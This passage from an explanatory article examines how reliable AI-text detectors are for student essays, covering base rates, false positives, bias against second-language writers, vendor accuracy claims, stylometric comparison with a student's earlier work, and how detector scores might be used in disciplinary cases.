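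| Human texts | 2,753 | 967 |

The false positive rate is 2,753 / (2,753 + 967), or 74%. Yet F1 is about 81:

F1 = 2 × 6,141 / (2 × 6,141 + 2,753 + 139) = 0.81

The formula for F1 does not include the 967 human texts that the classifier cleared. If it had cleared ten times as many and made the same number of errors, the false positive rate would have been 22%, but F1 would not have changed. Calling every text in this benchmark machine-written would give an F1 of 77, because most of them are. With human text as the positive class, the classifier's F1 is only 40. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, is about 61. Macro F1 is the benchmark's official measure, so the seventh place that Pudasaini and colleagues report for this classifier seems to be based on a different measure.

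The classifier missed only 2.2% of the machine texts, but it flagged 89% of all the texts. It flagged machine texts only 1.3 times as often as human ones (97.8% against 74.0%), so a flag is almost no evidence of machine authorship. It cleared human texts about 12 times as often as machine ones, so it would be more useful for clearing people than for accusing them.

### How many flagged texts are human

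Even a much better classifier can produce many false accusations if few of the texts are machine-written. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are machine-written, and a classifier catches 98% of them and wrongly flags 6% of the human ones. It flags 98 machine essays and 54 human essays, so 36% of the flagged essays are human. Pudasaini and colleagues' best classifier had roughly these error rates on PAN, but only 3% of the texts it flagged were human, because almost two thirds of the PAN texts are machine-written.

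A stricter threshold lowers the share of flagged essays that are human. If the classifier catches 80% of the machine essays and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones, it flags 80 machine essays and 9 human ones, so about 10% of the flagged essays are human. But it misses 20 machine essays instead of 2.

In general, if π is the share of texts that are machine-written, c the share of those that the classifier catches and f the false positive rate, then

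human share of flagged texts = (1 − π)f / [(1 − π)f + πc]

The table shows how strongly the result depends on π.

| Machine-written share of all texts | Human share of flagged texts (98% caught, 6% false positives) | Human share of flagged texts (80% caught, 1% false positives) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 10% | 36% | 10% |
| 2% | 75% | 38% |

The stricter example is close to what Shan and colleagues' 14 features achieved on fully generated text. If the 100 essays were instead human drafts that a model had edited, a test with the 17.5% detection rate reported earlier would flag about 18 of them, along with 9 essays written without machine help. A third of the flagged essays would be unassisted.

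A teacher rarely knows π, the share of a class's essays that are machine-written. The share is higher among essays the teacher already has good reason to suspect, for example because the student can't explain the argument. But if the teacher suspects an essay because its vocabulary seems too rich, and the classifier also measures vocabulary, a flag adds little new evidence.

Small error rates also add up over a student's career. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, states a false positive rate below 1% for whole documents, according to Pudasaini and colleagues. At exactly 1%, a student who submitted 40 unassisted essays would have a 33% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a student's writing habits recur from essay to essay, so some students may be flagged repeatedly and others never.

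### Checking a false positive rate

A stated error rate is useful only if it comes from texts like the one in question. Kirichenko summarises an audit by Jabarian and Imas (2025) in which open detectors flagged up to 78% of human text as machine-written. When the auditors capped the false positive rate at 0.5%, only one of the four systems, a commercial one, could still detect machine text.

A school could test a detector on essays its students wrote before 2022. If the detector flags none of 300 independent essays, the school can be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 1%, because at 1% the chance of no false flags would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 essays with none flagged. Five essays by each of 60 students would be weaker evidence than 300 essays by different students.

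### Short texts and formal writing

A classifier has little to count in a short text. In the COLING error analysis, the human texts wrongly flagged as machine-written averaged 221 words, and those correctly cleared averaged 421. The medians are closer, at 171 and 212, so a minority of long texts accounts for much of the gap between the averages.

Length can also bias a score. TTR is higher in shorter texts, so if a classifier trained on 250-word texts has learned to treat a high TTR as a sign of machine authorship, it will tend to flag human texts shorter than that.

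Detectors may wrongly flag technical writing as machine-written because its subject matter limits the choice of words. Pudasaini and colleagues mention false positives in technical texts but give no figures. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* cites work from 2023 in which detectors were especially prone to flag literature reviews. It also cites other work in which false positive rates reached about 8% for some types of medical journal.

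Kirichenko argues that strict instructions narrow a writer's wording and house rules standardise structure, which can make human text look machine-written. To isolate the effect of instructions, Kirichenko gave the same models the same tasks in different wordings, from a neutral technical brief to a request to avoid features typical of machine text. The change of wording shifted the scores from all four detection methods, three in one direction and the fourth, a language model acting as judge, in the other. Because all these texts were machine-written, the experiment shows that instructions affect the scores but does not measure how often formal human prose is misjudged.

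Some current commercial detectors rarely mistake formal human prose for machine writing. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 passages of about 500 words, which 99 well-known authors had published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction and only one was scientific writing. These were experienced writers, so the test provides little evidence about how the detectors judge students' work.

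### Second-language writers

The best-known evidence of bias comes from early detectors, several of which relied on perplexity. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays as machine-written, but were almost always right about the American essays.

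The proposed explanation is that writers with a limited vocabulary choose more predictable words, which lowers perplexity. The researchers tested this by changing the essays' wording. Liang's later thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), reports that false flags became less common when ChatGPT made the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and more common when it simplified the words in the American essays.

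The two groups of writers also differed in age, task and education, so language background was not the only possible cause of the gap. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to assert a general bias, but considered one plausible because second-language writers may stick more closely to standard phrasing.

Signals based on word counts may not have the same bias. Recent assistants tend to use a more diverse vocabulary than people do, so a classifier trained on their output may treat repetition as a sign of human authorship. Kendro and colleagues also found no significant difference in lexical diversity between first- and second-language writers. A classifier based on vocabulary could therefore be less likely to flag a second-language writer with a small vocabulary than a native speaker with a large one.

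#### Later tests

The size of the bias varies greatly between detectors. Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, ran 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, including 10,664 by English learners. Most detectors were more likely to flag the learners' essays, but the effect was usually small. Only four detectors showed an effect that was both statistically significant and large enough to matter by the researchers' standard.

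Three of those four were also poor detectors, with AUCs of 0.26, 0.48 and 0.67 on a benchmark of similar essays. The fourth had an AUC of 0.81. The best detector in the study, with an AUC of 0.99, gave the two groups almost identical scores. A biased detector may therefore also be too inaccurate to use.

The effect also seemed to depend on race. Seven detectors flagged essays by non-White learners significantly more often than other essays, while only one did so for White learners. Some of this contrast could come from sample size. The data contain 9,443 essays by non-White learners and only 1,221 by White learners, so an equally large difference is less likely to reach significance for White learners.

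To avoid comparing different writers, *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared each of 135,389 documents by non-native speakers, obtained from an editing company, with its professionally corrected version. Of the documents, 104,752 dated from 2022 or earlier, so any flags for machine authorship on these were almost certainly false.

| Detector | False positives, original | False positives, after human editing |
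|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same corrections led some detectors to rate texts as more likely to be machine-written and others to rate them as less likely. A second-language writer who pays for editing therefore can't know whether it will raise or lower the risk of a false flag. Type-token ratio (TTR) hardly changed, from 0.407 to 0.412 in a sample of 6,000 pairs of original and corrected texts, and changes in TTR had almost no correlation with changes in the detectors' scores.

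The absolute rates are less informative. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and applied a threshold of 0.5, which can be far too low for one detector and far too high for another. The study also included no machine texts, so the near-zero rate for Binoculars could mean either that it is accurate or that it would flag hardly any text at that threshold.

#### Other groups

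In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) tested the claim that detectors misjudge autistic writers. They ran a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 on Reddit posts from communities for autistic people and from general communities. It flagged 1.9% of the posts from autistic communities as AI-generated, and 1.5% of the others. When they cut each post to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%, so text length did not explain the gap. The difference is small, and the detector is too old to show what current ones would do.

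Detectors can also be biased in which machine texts they miss. Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, had a model write counterparts to texts from many social groups, matching each group's style. Four open detectors missed more of the machine texts written in the styles of underrepresented groups. This would make the detectors less useful for those groups, though it would not by itself lead to more false accusations.

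### The detector makers' results

Companies that sell detectors say they have largely solved the problem of bias against second-language writers. In a 2023 evaluation, Turnitin reported false positive rates of 1.4% for second-language writers and 1.3% for native speakers on texts of at least 300 words. Chambers and Kelley note that Turnitin found a significant gap for shorter texts.

Emi (2025), in *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?*, reports that the detector wrongly flagged eight of 25,021 second-language texts, a false positive rate of 0.032%. Emi, who works on Pangram, says this is not significantly higher than the detector's general rate of 0.01%. But at a rate of 0.01%, two or three false flags would be expected in a sample of this size, and eight or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The difference may therefore be real, though a rate of about one in 3,000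 is still very low.

GPTZero tested its newest model in November 2026 and reports no false positives among the original 91 TOEFL essays or among 10,402 American student essays, 914 of them by English learners. Zero errors in 91 essays is compatible with a true false-positive rate as high as 3%, and zero in 914 with a rate of about 0.3%. The American essays came from a part of the collection that GPTZero had kept out of training, but a school's own assignments could differ more from the training data.

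Epoch AI found that these detectors catch ordinary machine text, so their low false positive rates don't come from rarely flagging anything. Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai each missed at most 1% of passages that models wrote from a basic prompt. An easy way to escape detection more often is to have a model imitate five samples of an author's work, which raised the miss rates to 10%, 11% and 18% respectively. In scientific writing, the rates rose to between 24% and 29%.

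These products use far more information than a few counts, so none of this shows that a TTR threshold is safe. Emi describes a more relevant 2024 study, in which the testing company ETS trained simple detectors on hand-designed features, including perplexity, and tested them on about 2,000 essays by non-native speakers. The study found no bias against these writers when the training data included enough of their work. Whether a classifier based on counts is fair to a group may therefore depend on how much of that group's writing it was trained on.

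### Comparing a text with the writer's earlier work

Another approach is to compare a text with the same person's earlier writing. This removes the need for one standard that fits all human writers, so a student who always uses a varied vocabulary would no longer look suspicious for it. It also requires no samples from the model the student might have used.

*Human-AI Collaboration or Academic Misconduct?* (Oliveira, Mohoni and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach on three collections of student writing. The program measures function words, punctuation, word lengths, short character sequences and grammatical patterns, then calculates the difference between the disputed text and the known ones. A logistic regression classifier, trained only on human texts, uses these differences to classify the disputed text as the work of the same author or a different one.

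| Collection | Average words per text | AUC, students against other students | GPT-4 texts rejected | GPT-4 imitations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English essays by Swedish students | 841 | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |
| Short answers by Melbourne students | 106 | 0.79 | 60.7% | 73.8% |
| Reports by Melbourne software students | 1,007 | 0.83 | 78.9% | 80.0% |

GPT-4 wrote the imitations from one sample of the student's writing and instructions to copy its habits. The program rejected them more often than it rejected ordinary GPT-4 answers, perhaps because the model exaggerated the student's habits. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may imitate better.

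The method also rejected about 17% of the students' own short answers and 24% of their own reports. These estimates follow from the overall accuracy and the share of other people's texts rejected, both of which Oliveira and colleagues report. Applied to 1,000 reports, 100 of them by GPT-4, the method would reject about 79 machine reports and 216 genuine ones, so almost three quarters of the rejected reports would be the students' own work.

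#### What the comparison needs

The earlier texts must be the student's own, and writing done under supervision is the safest source. If a model helped with the earlier essays too, the new one may match them. The texts should also be long enough, and they should be similar in kind because an author's style can change a great deal between genres.

A few samples are not enough to learn how much a person's writing normally varies. Suppose a student's five earlier essays have an average MATTR of 0.77 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and a new essay scores 0.86. The new score is 4.5 standard deviations above the average. If the average and standard deviation were known exactly, a score that high would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 essays. But five essays give only rough estimates of both, and a t-test that accounts for this puts the chance at about 0.7%, even if the student's scores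 follow a bell curve. Testing a dozen features would make at least one result this unusual more likely.

Subject matter can also distort the comparison. One of the most influential features for the Swedish students' essays was the letter sequence "nur", apparently because an essay discussed a nurse. A student who writes about a new topic might seem to have changed style.

Even a real change in style does not show what caused it. The student may have improved, worked harder, followed a stricter template or received help from a tutor. Oliveira and colleagues chose features that a teacher can inspect, so that the teacher could discuss a mismatch with the student. Given the method's error rates, this is a better use of it than issuing a verdict.

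### Using a score in a disciplinary case

A plagiarism checker can show the passage it thinks a student copied, and anyone can compare the two texts. Chambers and Kelley point out that AI detectors offer no such source to check. A student could verify a counted feature, such as a type-token ratio of 0.62, but that would not establish who wrote the essay.

Pudasaini and colleagues recommend that institutions demand test results from relevant kinds of writing, an explanation of which features led to each verdict, and a rule against automatically punishing anyone based on a score before they use a detector in serious cases. An explanation can expose an obvious mistake, such as a flag caused by missing paragraph breaks, but it can't show that the remaining features are reliable.

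Human review is not much protection if the reviewer only rereads the text. In Stowe and colleagues' study, three expert annotators tried to distinguish student essays from continuations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and were right between 45% and 53% of the time. They showed no significant bias, but with only three annotators, the study could easily have missed a bias.

Bias can also affect which essays get checked. Emi warns that teachers may check second-language students' essays more often because they trust these students less. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of the essays it checks from every group, but a teacher checks one group's essays twice as often, students in that group will be falsely flagged twice as often. Checking every essay or a random selection would avoid this.

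Evidence about how the student wrote the essay can add more than a second stylistic test because it doesn't depend on the same features. In the earlier example, the test caught 98% of machine-written essays and wrongly flagged 6% of human ones, so a flag raised the probability of machine authorship from 10% to 64%. Suppose the student then produces notes and a detailed version history that are 20 times as likely if the student wrote the essay unassisted as if a machine wrote it. If this evidence is independent of the score, the probability falls to about 8%, below the original 10%.
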